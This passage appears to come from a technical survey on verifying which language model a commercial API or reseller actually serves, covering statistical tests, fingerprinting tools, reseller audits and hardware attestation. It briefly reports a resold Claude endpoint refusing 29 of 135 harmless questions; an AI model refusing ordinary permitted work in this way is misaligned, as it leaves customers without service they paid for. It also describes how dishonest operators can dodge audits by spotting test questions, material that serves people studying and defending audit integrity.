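The figures still vary a little between identical requests, because a server processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore average over repeated requests. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in two sets of requests, the difference is

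S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where n is the number of different tokens that appear. Random splits of the pooled requests then show how large S would be by chance.

A test based on log-probabilities distinguished 290 slightly altered versions of five small models from the originals with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned log-probabilities.

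Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get some of the same sensitivity from text alone. They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At temperature zero, the endpoint returns sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in the weights is enough to break the tie. In tests on nine small models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 for about $2 a year, while the best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at that price. In 23 days of monitoring, it found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One was an endpoint for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and the provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

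Both methods compared commercial endpoints with their own past behaviour. This can catch a provider that swaps models later, but not one that has served the wrong model from the start. To catch the latter, the auditor needs log-probabilities from a trusted copy of the claimed model, and even an honest provider's figures may differ slightly from the copy's because of its hardware and software.

### What a rejection means

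A rejection is evidence that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's, but it doesn't show why. As Miao and colleagues point out, their test alone can't distinguish another model from a hidden system prompt, added retrieval or some other change in how the provider serves the model. A p-value of 0.001 means that chance would rarely produce such a large difference, not that fraud is 99.9% likely.

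Even a trivial difference in formatting can make a test reject an endpoint in every trial. When Zhu and colleagues tested Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral-7B, the MMD test rejected it in every trial and the rank test in only 19%. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, so the MMD test's kernel, which compares texts position by position, found very few matches. When they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

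To name a substitute, the auditor needs a further step and a list of candidates. If n(z) is the number of times the endpoint gave answer z, Miao and colleagues choose the candidate s and the share of diverted requests ε that maximise

Σ n(z) log[ (1 − ε) P(z) + ε Rₛ(z) ],

where the sum is over all questions and answers, P is the advertised model's distribution and Rₛ is the candidate's. This finds the best explanation among those on offer, which may not be the true one. Suppose that the reference model in the colour example is the advertised model, and the endpoint says red 40% of the time, blue 30% and green 30%. A provider that diverts half of its requests to a model with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% would produce exactly these figures. So would one that diverts a quarter of them to a model with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and an unusual system prompt might do the same with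 no substitute at all. More questions can separate the two models, but if the cause is a system prompt, the calculation may still name the closest candidate.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduces false alarms by allowing for some disagreement. It uses obscure factual questions to which the reference model consistently gives the same numerical answer, even if that answer is wrong. It then measures how often the reference model disagrees with its own earlier answers and takes a cautious upper limit on that rate. If the limit is 10% and the endpoint answers 100 questions, the test rejects the endpoint at 16 or more disagreements. The test caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was in the same or a cheaper price tier, and it rejected none of 16 honest endpoints. With so few honest endpoints, however, a test with a true false positive rate of 10% would still pass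 all of them about one time in five.

### Why passing is not a certificate

A provider that diverts only some requests is much harder to catch. If the endpoint's distribution is Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, then the difference between the average features of P and Q is ε times the difference between those of P and R. Squaring it gives

MMD(P, Q) = ε² MMD(P, R).

If a provider diverts 10% of requests to another model, the MMD is therefore one hundredth of its value under full substitution. In the colour example it falls from 0.08 to 0.0008, which is very hard to detect with a few hundred answers.

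A test that tolerates more variation among honest providers also misses more substitution. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies adapted the MMD and rank tests so that providers using a range of ordinary temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts would pass. With 200 requests, neither adapted test caught a provider that diverted 10% of requests to the main substitutes the researchers tried. Their own method adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts individual answers that remain very improbable under the advertised model. It caught the same substitution in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the model and settings. But when one version of Qwen3.6-27B replaced Qwen3.8-27B under typical user settings, the method caught 10% substitution in no audits and 25% substitution in only 7%.

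This problem may have affected the 2024 audit, in which all of Together's endpoints passed even though the company had disclosed that it used quantisation. The quantisation may have been too mild to matter, or the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. This is easier when the auditor repeats one question 50 times than when it uses ordinary prompts once each, as in the rank test.

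An auditor can make a pass more informative by stating what the test would probably have detected. If an endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B passes API-TAIL's test with 200 short answers, it almost certainly isn't sending 10% of requests to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because the test detected that in nearly every simulated audit. But it could easily be sending 10% to the previous Qwen release, which the test detected only about a third of the time.

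## How system prompts and serving settings blur the signal

Most verification tests compare an endpoint with a reference model that runs under one particular configuration. An honest provider may run the same weights under a different one, and its answers then follow a different distribution. Temperature is the simplest case. Suppose that, at some point in an answer, a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 0.5, the two values are therefore squared and rescaled to add up to 1:

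0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94, and 0.2² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.06.

An auditor who collects 100 answers from a reference at temperature 1 and 100 from an endpoint at temperature 0.5 will see the first token about 80 times from the reference and 94 times from the endpoint. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. A test for equal distributions would therefore flag the endpoint, even though the endpoint serves the advertised weights.

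### Prompts, documents and precision

A hidden system prompt changes the text that the model continues, so it can change the model's answers completely. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024), in *TRAP*, asked Llama-2-13B-chat for a random string of four digits. Under its default system prompt, the model always wrote 4529. Under a prompt for a marketing assistant it always wrote 8273, and under one for a Shakespearean writing assistant it wrote 2341. Neither prompt was related to random numbers. If an auditor's reference used the default prompt and the endpoint used one of the other two, the reference and the endpoint would have no answers in common.

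Retrieved documents also become part of the prompt, but they change from one question to the next. A model tends to reuse terms and figures from a relevant document in its prompt. Two honest services that run the same model over different document collections may therefore give similar replies to small talk but different ones on the subjects their documents cover.

Lower precision shifts every token's raw score slightly. This rarely matters when one token is far ahead, but it can reverse the order of two that are nearly tied. The higher-precision and lower-precision answers may then diverge, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

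Two servers that store the weights at the same precision can still compute slightly different numbers, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s together first. The order of additions on a server can depend on how much text it processes at once, and *AS²D* (2026) notes that these differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, even without random sampling. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which the batch size, the number and type of processors, and the precision all materially changed a model's answers.

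The serving software also affects a model's responses. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the weights, hardware and sampling settings fixed and changed only the serving software. Benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 percentage points across five programs. These differences are regular enough to identify the software. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that identifies parts of the serving system with about 99.7% accuracy, even when the model has an application's own system prompt. But the attacker must first extract that prompt, and accuracy drops substantially if the endpoint uses a temperature that was absent from the attack's training data.

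### Measured losses under changed system prompts

TRAP was an early attempt to check whether an application secretly uses a particular model, for example in breach of its licence. The model's owner adds 20 tokens, mostly gibberish, to a request for random digits, and repeatedly replaces tokens to make the model more likely to answer with a number chosen in advance. Other models should still answer more or less at random. With four-digit targets, Gubri and colleagues got the chosen number from three small models in 95% to 100% of attempts, and from other models in at most 0.2%.

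The rate for Llama-2-7B-chat stayed above 80% at temperatures below 1. Results were mixed under eight other system prompts, and Gubri and colleagues concluded that the method "is not robust to some system prompts". This weakness is expected because the search tunes the string to the model's behaviour in one exact context.

Comparing ordinary text avoids the gibberish, but the results are still sensitive to context. Wang and colleagues changed only the system prompts of five small models. A single space was enough for the MMD test to flag three of them as different models and for the rank test to flag one. Under a customer-service prompt, the rank test flagged all five.

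Hidden text of this kind seems to be common. APIs usually report the number of prompt tokens, so an auditor can compare that number with a count of the tokens sent. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the model's official template, the standard text that surrounds each message. They then tested nine endpoints for open-weight models. Five had surplus tokens, and the MMD test flagged all five, while the tool-choice test flagged only the one with the largest surplus, 25 tokens. This is consistent with false alarms caused by hidden prompts, but the MMD test also flagged three of the four endpoints without a surplus, so hidden prompts can't explain all of its rejections. The providers have not disclosed what they were running.

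System prompts can also lead an observer to name the wrong model. Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint under 18 system prompts, along with ZeroPrint, which measures how much a model's answers change when a question changes slightly. ZeroPrint was right in 48.1% of cases when its reference answers came from one general system prompt and there were 27 candidates, and in 78.2% when they came from many system prompts and there were 12 candidates. LLMmap's accuracy rose too, by about 21 percentage points. The shorter candidate list probably explains only a small part of these gains, since AdaptPrint gained only about six points with its references unchanged. Collecting references under varied prompts, as LLMmap's developers did for their training data, therefore recovers much of the lost accuracy.

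Refusals also make a model harder to identify. In Li and colleagues' tests, the off-topic filter that blocked most of LLMmap's questions also rejected 62% of the pairings of a service with a ZeroPrint question, and 89% of the pairings with a Wikipedia extract used in the MMD test. If a service replaces each blocked answer with a fixed sentence, the reply is the same whichever model is behind it.

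### What more queries can average out

The difference that an auditor observes has three parts:

observed difference = effect of the model + effect of the settings + sampling error.

Sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. In the temperature example, the typical error in the gap between the two shares is about 0.05 with 100 answers from each side and 0.005 with 10,000, but the gap itself remains 0.14. More queries also average out effects that vary between requests, such as those of server load, provided that the reference answers come from similar conditions. They don't remove the effect of a fixed system prompt, temperature or precision.

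More queries make a fixed difference easier to detect. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports a method for telling apart two agents that differ only in their system prompts. Its AUC was 0.768 with a single pair of conversations and 0.943 with 50 conversations per agent.

With enough responses, a statistical test will detect even a trivial difference. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R.A. Fisher was great, using two questions that were nearly identical except that one left the dots out of his initials. The model answered "Yes" to one question 87.0% of the time and to the other 94.8% of the time. With only a few answers to each, a standard test usually detects no difference. With 168,700 answers to each, the p-value is practically zero, although few people would care about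 the difference.

Asking different questions can identify a model more reliably than repeating one, because a system prompt may distort some answers much more than others. With a single starting question, AdaptPrint picked the correct model out of 27 in 56% to 66% of cases, depending on the question, compared with 80.6% with all three. Part of this gain comes from lower sampling error. Using different questions helps less when the system prompt changes every answer in the same way, for instance by asking for short replies.

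### Allowing for legitimate settings

An auditor can instead change the hypothesis being tested. Under a simple null hypothesis, the endpoint's answers follow one reference distribution. A composite null hypothesis allows any distribution in a set. For an API, it is that the endpoint runs the claimed model under some legitimate configuration c:

Q(y | x) = P_c(y | x) for some c in C and for every prompt x,

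where Q is the endpoint's distribution, P_c is the claimed model's distribution under configuration c, and C is the set of configurations that the auditor accepts.

Acharyya and colleagues use this idea to allow for harmless rewordings of a yes-or-no question. If p′ is the observed share of "Yes" answers to the question under test and pⱼ is the share for acceptable wording j, their statistic is

T = min |pⱼ − p′|,

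the distance to the nearest acceptable wording. The test rejects only if T exceeds a tolerance.

The same calculation works for temperatures. Suppose an auditor accepts temperatures of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, at which the first token in the earlier example has probabilities of 80%, 86% and 94%. An endpoint that returns this token 93% of the time is one percentage point from the nearest accepted value, while one that returns it 60% of the time is 20 points away. But a different model that returns it 85% of the time would also pass. A larger set C therefore reduces the risk of rejecting an honest provider but increases the risk of accepting a substitute model.

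Testing several prompts limits this problem, because a single configuration has to explain all the answers. Suppose the claimed model gives its two leading tokens probabilities of 60% and 40% on a second prompt at temperature 1, which become 69% and 31% at 0.5. An endpoint that gives the leading token 94% on the first prompt and 50% on the second doesn't match the claimed model at any temperature.

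The auditor still has to decide which configurations belong in C. A statistical test can't determine whether four-bit weights or an undisclosed system prompt is acceptable, because that depends on what the provider promised.

### How API-TAIL adjusts for temperature

*API-TAIL* turns the composite null into a practical test for open-weight models. The auditor sends, for example, 200 prompts once each and evaluates the answers with a local copy of the claimed model.

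**Scoring each answer.** For the token at position t, let sₜ be its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. Let Hₜ be the average surprisal that the model would produce at that position and σₜ² its variance. The score of the whole answer is

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σ σₜ²).

A typical answer scores about 0, and an unusually improbable one scores well above 0. Suppose an answer has 25 positions, each with the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 from the temperature example. At T = 1, it should contain five of the less likely tokens on average, with a standard deviation of two, so an answer with seven of them has a score of (7 − 5) ÷ 2 = 1.

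**Aligning the temperature.** The method recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and selects the one at which they add up to nearly zero. This removes a shift that all the answers share and makes the odd ones easier to see. If the endpoint in the example runs at 0.5, its answers contain about 1.5 of the less likely tokens on average, and their average score is about −1.8 at T = 1 and zero at T = 0.5. If a substitute wrote the answer with seven such tokens, that answer's score rises from 1 at T = 1 to about 4.7 at T = 0.5.

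The method counts the answers that score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the auditor runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, rules that exclude unlikely tokens, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and lower precision. For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 audits of an honest provider and finds the count that only about 5% of them exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts, which was between five and eight answers out of 200 in the paper's four sets of tests.

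The researchers tried the method on 26 endpoints they considered honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it. They judged this from the providers' documentation and a short check that each endpoint applied the requested temperature. The highest false positive rate was 6.9%, below their limit of 10%.

They also used six substitute models to simulate providers that diverted 10% of requests. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, testing with 200 requests detected the diversion at least 69% of the time, and the median was 99%. More requests usually improved detection. For the previous Qwen release, served by an outside provider, doubling the number of requests raised the detection rate on short answers from 33% to 62%.

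The substitute that went undetected under typical user settings was this same Qwen release on its developer's own platform. Doubling the requests to 400 didn't help, although with that many requests the test caught diversion to the outside provider's version 93% of the time. The way a provider serves a substitute can therefore hide it, just as unusual settings can make an honest endpoint look suspicious.

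The test protects honest providers only when their settings are like those in the auditor's set. When the researchers left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers. They had excluded ten endpoints with unusual settings from the main group of 26. One of the excluded endpoints openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Endpoints with four-bit weights passed almost every audit with short answers, but two that served Gemma and also ignored the requested temperature failed about 35% of audits with long answers.

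### Asking for facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

KBF, which Fang and colleagues named after the "knowledge boundary", uses questions whose answers should depend little on the settings. One question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an obscure chemical, and GPT-5.4 consistently answers 126 °C. A system prompt usually sets a model's role, tone and format, so it directly affects style. The model has to recall boiling points from training, because the prompt rarely mentions them. Temperature also matters less when the model strongly prefers one answer. When the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.98 rises only to 0.9996, while a token with a probability of 0.8 rises to 0.94.

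The questions have to be moderately hard. Fang and colleagues compared three levels of difficulty on four models. On common facts, other models gave the same answer as the reference model 78% to 96% of the time, so these facts did little to tell models apart. On the most obscure facts, the reference model repeated its own answer only 39% to 45% of the time. On facts of medium difficulty, it repeated its answer 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched it 44% to 79% of the time. Some of this consistency comes from selection, because KBF repeats each candidate question under changed conditions, including a temperature of 0.7, and discards those with inconsistent answers.

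KBF detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls. It also raised none in a later test with new questions and 28 models, 13 of them new. If its false positive rate were 10%, all 44 controls would pass only about 1% of the time, assuming they were independent.

A harder test used five models under six configurations, which combined various role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents.

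| Method | Honest endpoints flagged, out of 30 | Substitutions caught, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| Random strings (Zhang and colleagues) | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| MMD test | 29 | 60 |

The MMD test caught every substitution only because it flagged almost everything. In the main test, it wrongly flagged one of the 16 controls, so most of its errors here probably come from the mismatch between the endpoint's settings and the reference's. Fang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and had to adapt some of the other methods to the task, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

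Settings can also affect KBF's answers. Under a system prompt to give approximate answers, 20% of Kimi-K2-0905's answers no longer matched, and the test wrongly rejected the model. It also rejected GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 1. Retrieval could have a similar effect if the documents contained the facts being tested. If a reseller secretly added such documents, Fang and colleagues would not consider the rejection a false alarm, because they would count the result as a different service.

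KBF accepted all nine endpoints that Fang and colleagues used to test quantised versions of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. That suits a customer who only wants to know which model is running, but a customer who paid for full precision would want the test to flag quantised versions. A more sensitive comparison, which matched answers question by question, distinguished three of the five GLM-4.7 providers from the full-precision reference.

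## What a failed fingerprint test proves about a commercial API

Someone auditing a commercial service usually can't find out whether a fingerprint test was right because, unlike researchers in a laboratory, they don't know which model wrote each answer. The problem is worst with resellers, which buy and resell access to other companies' models. A reseller can send each request wherever it chooses, and the customer sees only the reply.

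### An audit of three resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* examines "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in regions where the official APIs are unavailable, without documenting where their access comes from. The auditors searched the code accompanying papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 called at least one shadow API. A wider search of GitHub brought the total to 17 services used in 187 papers. If one of these services substitutes models, a paper may report results for a model that its researchers never tested. The operators of 15 of the 17 services did not disclose a verifiable identity, and four services have since closed.

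Between September and December 2025, the auditors tested three of the more popular resellers, which they call A, E and H. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. The auditors used LLMmap and added 18 newer models to its original list of 42. For each endpoint, LLMmap gave the best match and its distance, where a smaller distance means more similar answers. The auditors also ran LLMmap on the official APIs to see how far a genuine model's answers usually are from its own signature.

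Of the 24 endpoints, 13 matched the advertised model and 11 (46%) matched a different one. Three of the 13, however, were more than 1.25 times as far from the advertised model's signature as the official API was.

| Advertised model | Reseller | Best match | Distance to best match | Official API's distance to the advertised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 20.0 |
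| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | E | GLM-4-9B | 23.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A | Gemini-2.5-flash | 17.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | E | Gemini-2.5-flash | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | 23.4 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | H | DeepSeek-Chat | 22.7 | 17.0 |

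In only four of the 11 mismatches, LLMmap identified another developer's model (GLM-4-9B twice, Qwen2.5-7B once and Gemma-2-9B once). In the other seven, it identified a model related to the advertised one, and many of LLMmap's errors are confusions between related models. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat were the same V3.2 model with thinking on and off, respectively, so a wrong setting could explain those two mismatches.

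Some of the supposed substitutions would also have cost the reseller money. GPT-5's official price was five times that of GPT-5-mini. Gemini-2.5-flash cost three times as much as Gemini-2.0-flash for input and about six times as much for output. Reseller E charged $0.07 per million input tokens for Gemini-2.0-flash, while the official price of Gemini-2.5-flash, which it supposedly served instead, was $0.30. A reseller might still redirect requests for an older model to its successor, but it wouldn't have the usual motive for substitution, which is to save money.

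The distances also cast doubt on some of the matches. LLMmap always returns the nearest model on its list, even if none is close. In seven of the 11 cases, the tested API was farther from its best match than the official API was from the advertised model. Typical distances vary between models, so a fairer comparison uses the official API of the matched model. The audit gives that distance for five mismatches. The two Gemini-2.5-flash matches, at 17.0 and 14.1, are about as close as the official Gemini-2.5-flash, at 15.2. The other three are 1.4 to 1.9 times as far away as the official version of the matched model.

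The GLM-4-9B matches are also hard to reconcile with the endpoints' accuracy. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the two GPT-5 endpoints scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model with nine billion parameters should do far worse. Qwen2.5-7B, a similarly sized model, solved about 3% of the problems when the auditors ran it themselves. GLM-4-9B was therefore probably not solving the mathematics problems. The endpoints probably did differ from the official GPT-5, however, because the MMD test rejected both of them on mathematics and on science questions.

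The strongest evidence of substitution is for GPT-4o-mini at reseller H. The endpoint matches Qwen2.5-7B fairly closely, it failed the MMD test on both sets of questions, and its AIME accuracy fell sharply. Qwen2.5-7B would produce a similar pattern, because it nearly equals GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions (43% against 45%) but does worse on AIME (3% against 14%). However, with only 30 AIME problems, that gap is about three problems.

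*Real Money, Fake Models* calls it a "deceptive model claim" when a reseller sells an endpoint under one model's name but its fingerprint matches a different model. The definition applies regardless of the operator's intent, but it still relies on the fingerprint to identify the model correctly. For several of these endpoints, the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the service differs from the official one.

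### Passing identification with much worse answers

All three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints matched the advertised model. But on 1,273 medical exam questions, the official API was right 84% of the time and the resellers about 37% of the time. On a legal reasoning test, the official API's accuracy was 77% and the resellers' was between 35% and 37%.

The auditors suggest that the resellers served the real model with its thinking switched off or sharply reduced to save money. That would leave the fingerprint largely intact, but two other results from the audit suggest it isn't the full explanation. The official DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't use a thinking mode, got 73% of the same medical questions right, so a lack of thinking alone needn't lower accuracy to 37%. The resellers' answers to the AIME problems also varied widely in length, with a standard deviation of about 16,500 tokens at A and 14,200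 at H, compared with 8,200 for the official API. Answers from a model that never thinks at length would probably not vary so much.

The three resellers also failed to nearly the same extent. Each reseller and the official API were either both right or both wrong on 49.6% or 49.7% of the medical questions. The resellers may have shared a supplier (reseller E alone drew on more than 54), or their software may have had the same problem handling the auditors' requests. Either seems more likely than three separate decisions to cut costs by the same amount, but the published results aren't enough to determine the cause.

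LLMmap's training makes it insensitive to serving settings, so it may not detect when a reseller serves the right model badly. The MMD test rejected all three endpoints on two sets of harmful requests, but none of them on AIME. A customer who cares about medical accuracy would learn more from testing the API on medical questions.

### How often a flag is right

The auditors built six endpoints of their own to estimate their methods' error rates. Three served the advertised model. The others served GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner. LLMmap wrongly flagged genuine endpoints in 3% of decisions and missed substitutions in 5%. The MMD test had a similar false positive rate, 4.7%, but missed 18.7% of substitutions.

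A 3% false positive rate doesn't mean that a flag is right 97% of the time. That also depends on how many endpoints cheat. If b is the share that cheat, w the test's power and f its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = bw ÷ [bw + (1 − b)f].

Suppose an auditor uses LLMmap to test 1,000 endpoints, and 100 of them have operators who cheat. LLMmap flags 95 of those 100 and 27 of the other 900, so about 78% of its flags are right. If only 10 have operators who cheat, it flags about 9.5 of those and about 30 of the other 990, so only about 24% of its flags are right.

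In the reseller audit, LLMmap flagged 11 of 24 endpoints. If all 24 had served the models they advertised, a 3% false positive rate would have produced fewer than one flag on average. Most of the 11 flags must therefore be right, but this conclusion depends heavily on the 3% figure.

### Why laboratory error rates may not carry over

The controlled test included only three honest endpoints. The auditors repeated the test on samples of answers from each, which shows how often LLMmap errs by chance on those three, but not how often an honest endpoint has settings that consistently cause errors. Finding none among three is weak evidence that such endpoints are rare. Even if 63% of honest endpoints had such settings, three chosen at random would all lack them about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The three dishonest endpoints were also favourable cases, because the auditors copied substitutions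 that LLMmap had already reported and every substitute was on its list.

Fang and colleagues found much higher false positive rates when they tested LLMmap on other models. It wrongly flagged five of 16 honest endpoints (31%), and 63% when they changed the prompts and settings. They adapted LLMmap to give a yes-or-no verdict, so these rates may not apply to the reseller audit. If they did, the auditors should have expected seven or eight false flags among 24 honest endpoints at the 31% rate, and about 15 at the 63% rate, which is more than they found. If 10% of endpoints cheat and the false positive rate is 31%, only about a quarter of flags would be right, even if the test misses only 5% of substitutions.

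Small changes to the settings can make a fingerprint test reject the correct model almost every time. Miao and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model four mild instructions, such as answering in lower case or in a structured format. Their multiple-choice test rejected the unchanged model in at least 99% of audits under each instruction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, passing at least 69% of audits under each minor change. A false positive rate measured on one model may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for another.

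An endpoint can also fail a test and later pass it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked each question five times, using questions that the official model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss, and compared the share of correct answers with that of the official API. They first flagged 14 of the 36 combinations of reseller and model. When they retested 35 combinations 11 to 18 days later, including all 14, five flags disappeared and two new ones appeared. Three of the five had been close to the threshold for a flag. In the other two, the gap in accuracy fell from 18 to 1 percentage points and from 24 to 3. A change in the service could explain these drops, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often the official API's own result would change if it were tested the same way.

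A failed test may also have causes other than substitution. For one short request, the official API reported 36 input tokens, while three resellers reported about 4,400. A hidden system prompt would explain both the extra tokens and the changed answers, although the resellers could also have inflated the count. All five resellers that reported more than 4,000 extra tokens for some requests were flagged at least once in each round. One of them appeared to wrap requests in a coding assistant, which added about 59,500 tokens. At a different reseller, Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless questions, and the difference in accuracy disappeared when refusals were excluded.

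These causes may still justify a complaint, but not the complaint that the reseller used another model. A customer who pays for thousands of unexplained tokens, or whose requests are refused for no good reason, isn't getting the official service.

Comparing two versions of a model from the same reseller can rule out some alternative explanations for a failed test. Fang and colleagues tested seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. Their test of factual questions flagged the cheap version on five platforms and the expensive version on only one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the counts were two and one. The two versions share a platform and an advertised model, so the auditor's choice of reference can't easily explain the difference. The operator could still be using different prompts or settings for the cheaper version.

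Price is a less reliable guide across resellers. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of ten that didn't. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if price were unrelated to being flagged. The resellers were not a random sample, so the difference among all resellers may be larger or smaller.

### Substituting only some of the answers

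A dishonest operator can make detection harder by diverting only a fraction ε of requests. If D is the distance between the average features of the advertised model's answers and those of the substitute's, the endpoint's distance from the advertised model is only εD. (The MMD is the square of this distance, which is why it shrinks in proportion to ε².) With n answers from each side, the auditor measures each average with a typical error of about σ/√n, where σ describes how much individual answers vary. To stand out, the distance has to be some multiple k of this error, which requires

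n ≥ k²σ² ÷ (ε²D²).

The number of answers needed to detect a substitute model grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the fraction of answers that come from the substitute. If 100 answers are enough to detect full substitution, detecting 10% substitution takes about 10,000, and 5% takes about 40,000.

The queries may still be affordable. For the models that Miao and colleagues priced, an audit with a hundred times as many requests as theirs would cost at most $4.80, though it would also need more reference answers. The larger problem is that a test sensitive enough to detect 10% substitution also detects small differences in settings.

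Cai and colleagues ran the MMD test on answers from large Llama models mixed with answers from their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an endpoint serving only the original model.

Detection is easier when the substitute is clearly weaker. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, replacing a quarter of Claude Opus 5's answers with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered a flag every time. Replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of its cheaper relative GPT-6 Luna triggered one only 4% of the time, and replacing half did so 78% of the time. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using the same substitute answers that they used in the simulations.

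Individual answers can sometimes reveal a mixture of models better than an average can. One reseller that Wu and colleagues tested passed the first round but failed the second. Some answers from its GPT-6 Astra endpoint stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were correct. Sending some requests to an older model would produce this pattern, though the pattern doesn't identify the older model.

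If the auditor already suspects a particular substitute, it may be more useful to estimate its share of the responses, ε, than to test whether ε is zero. In simulations by Miao and colleagues with a true share of 50%, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points with 250 requests and three with 1,000. But the simulations used stored answers, always included the true substitute in the list of candidates, and kept the settings unchanged.

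All these calculations assume that the operator doesn't recognise the test questions and send them to the genuine model. If it does, repeating the test won't help. An operator can also adapt a weaker model to pass a known fingerprint test, as research cited by Wu and colleagues shows.

### Checking the weights with hardware

Hardware attestation avoids some of these problems because it checks what a server is running rather than the answers it returns. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the server's operator can't read or change while a program is running. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could run a language model inside one.

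The server starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor computes a hash of the machine's core software. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the data changes. A startup program then checks the rest of the software on the disk, including the program that runs the model. That program checks the hash of the model's weights. The protection can also cover the graphics processor, which does most of the calculations, if it is a recent one from Nvidia. Finally, the processor signs a report of its measurements, which the customer compares with the expected values.

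The customer also has to know that the report describes the machine answering the requests. The protected program creates its own encryption key, which the customer uses to set up the connection, so the operator can't show a report from an honest server while another server handles the requests.

For an open-weight model, anyone can compute the expected hash from the published files. A quantised version would have a different hash, even if its answers were almost impossible to distinguish from the original's. A proprietary model has no published files, so outsiders have to trust the developer about what its weights are, although they can check that the model name always refers to the same ones.

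Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a model by running Llama-3-8B on one graphics processor. With one request at a time, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or about 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, it fell from 971 to 943, or 3%, and this figure matters more to a busy provider. The wait for the first token rose by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. The slowdown might be different for a much larger model spread over many processors.

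The main obstacle is that the provider has to cooperate. It needs suitable hardware and has to publish the software that runs the model so outsiders can check it, although the weights can stay secret. Customers also have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. And matching weights don't guarantee good answers. If a setting caused Gemini-2.5-flash's poor medical results, a hash of the weights would not have revealed it, but a check that also covered the settings could have.

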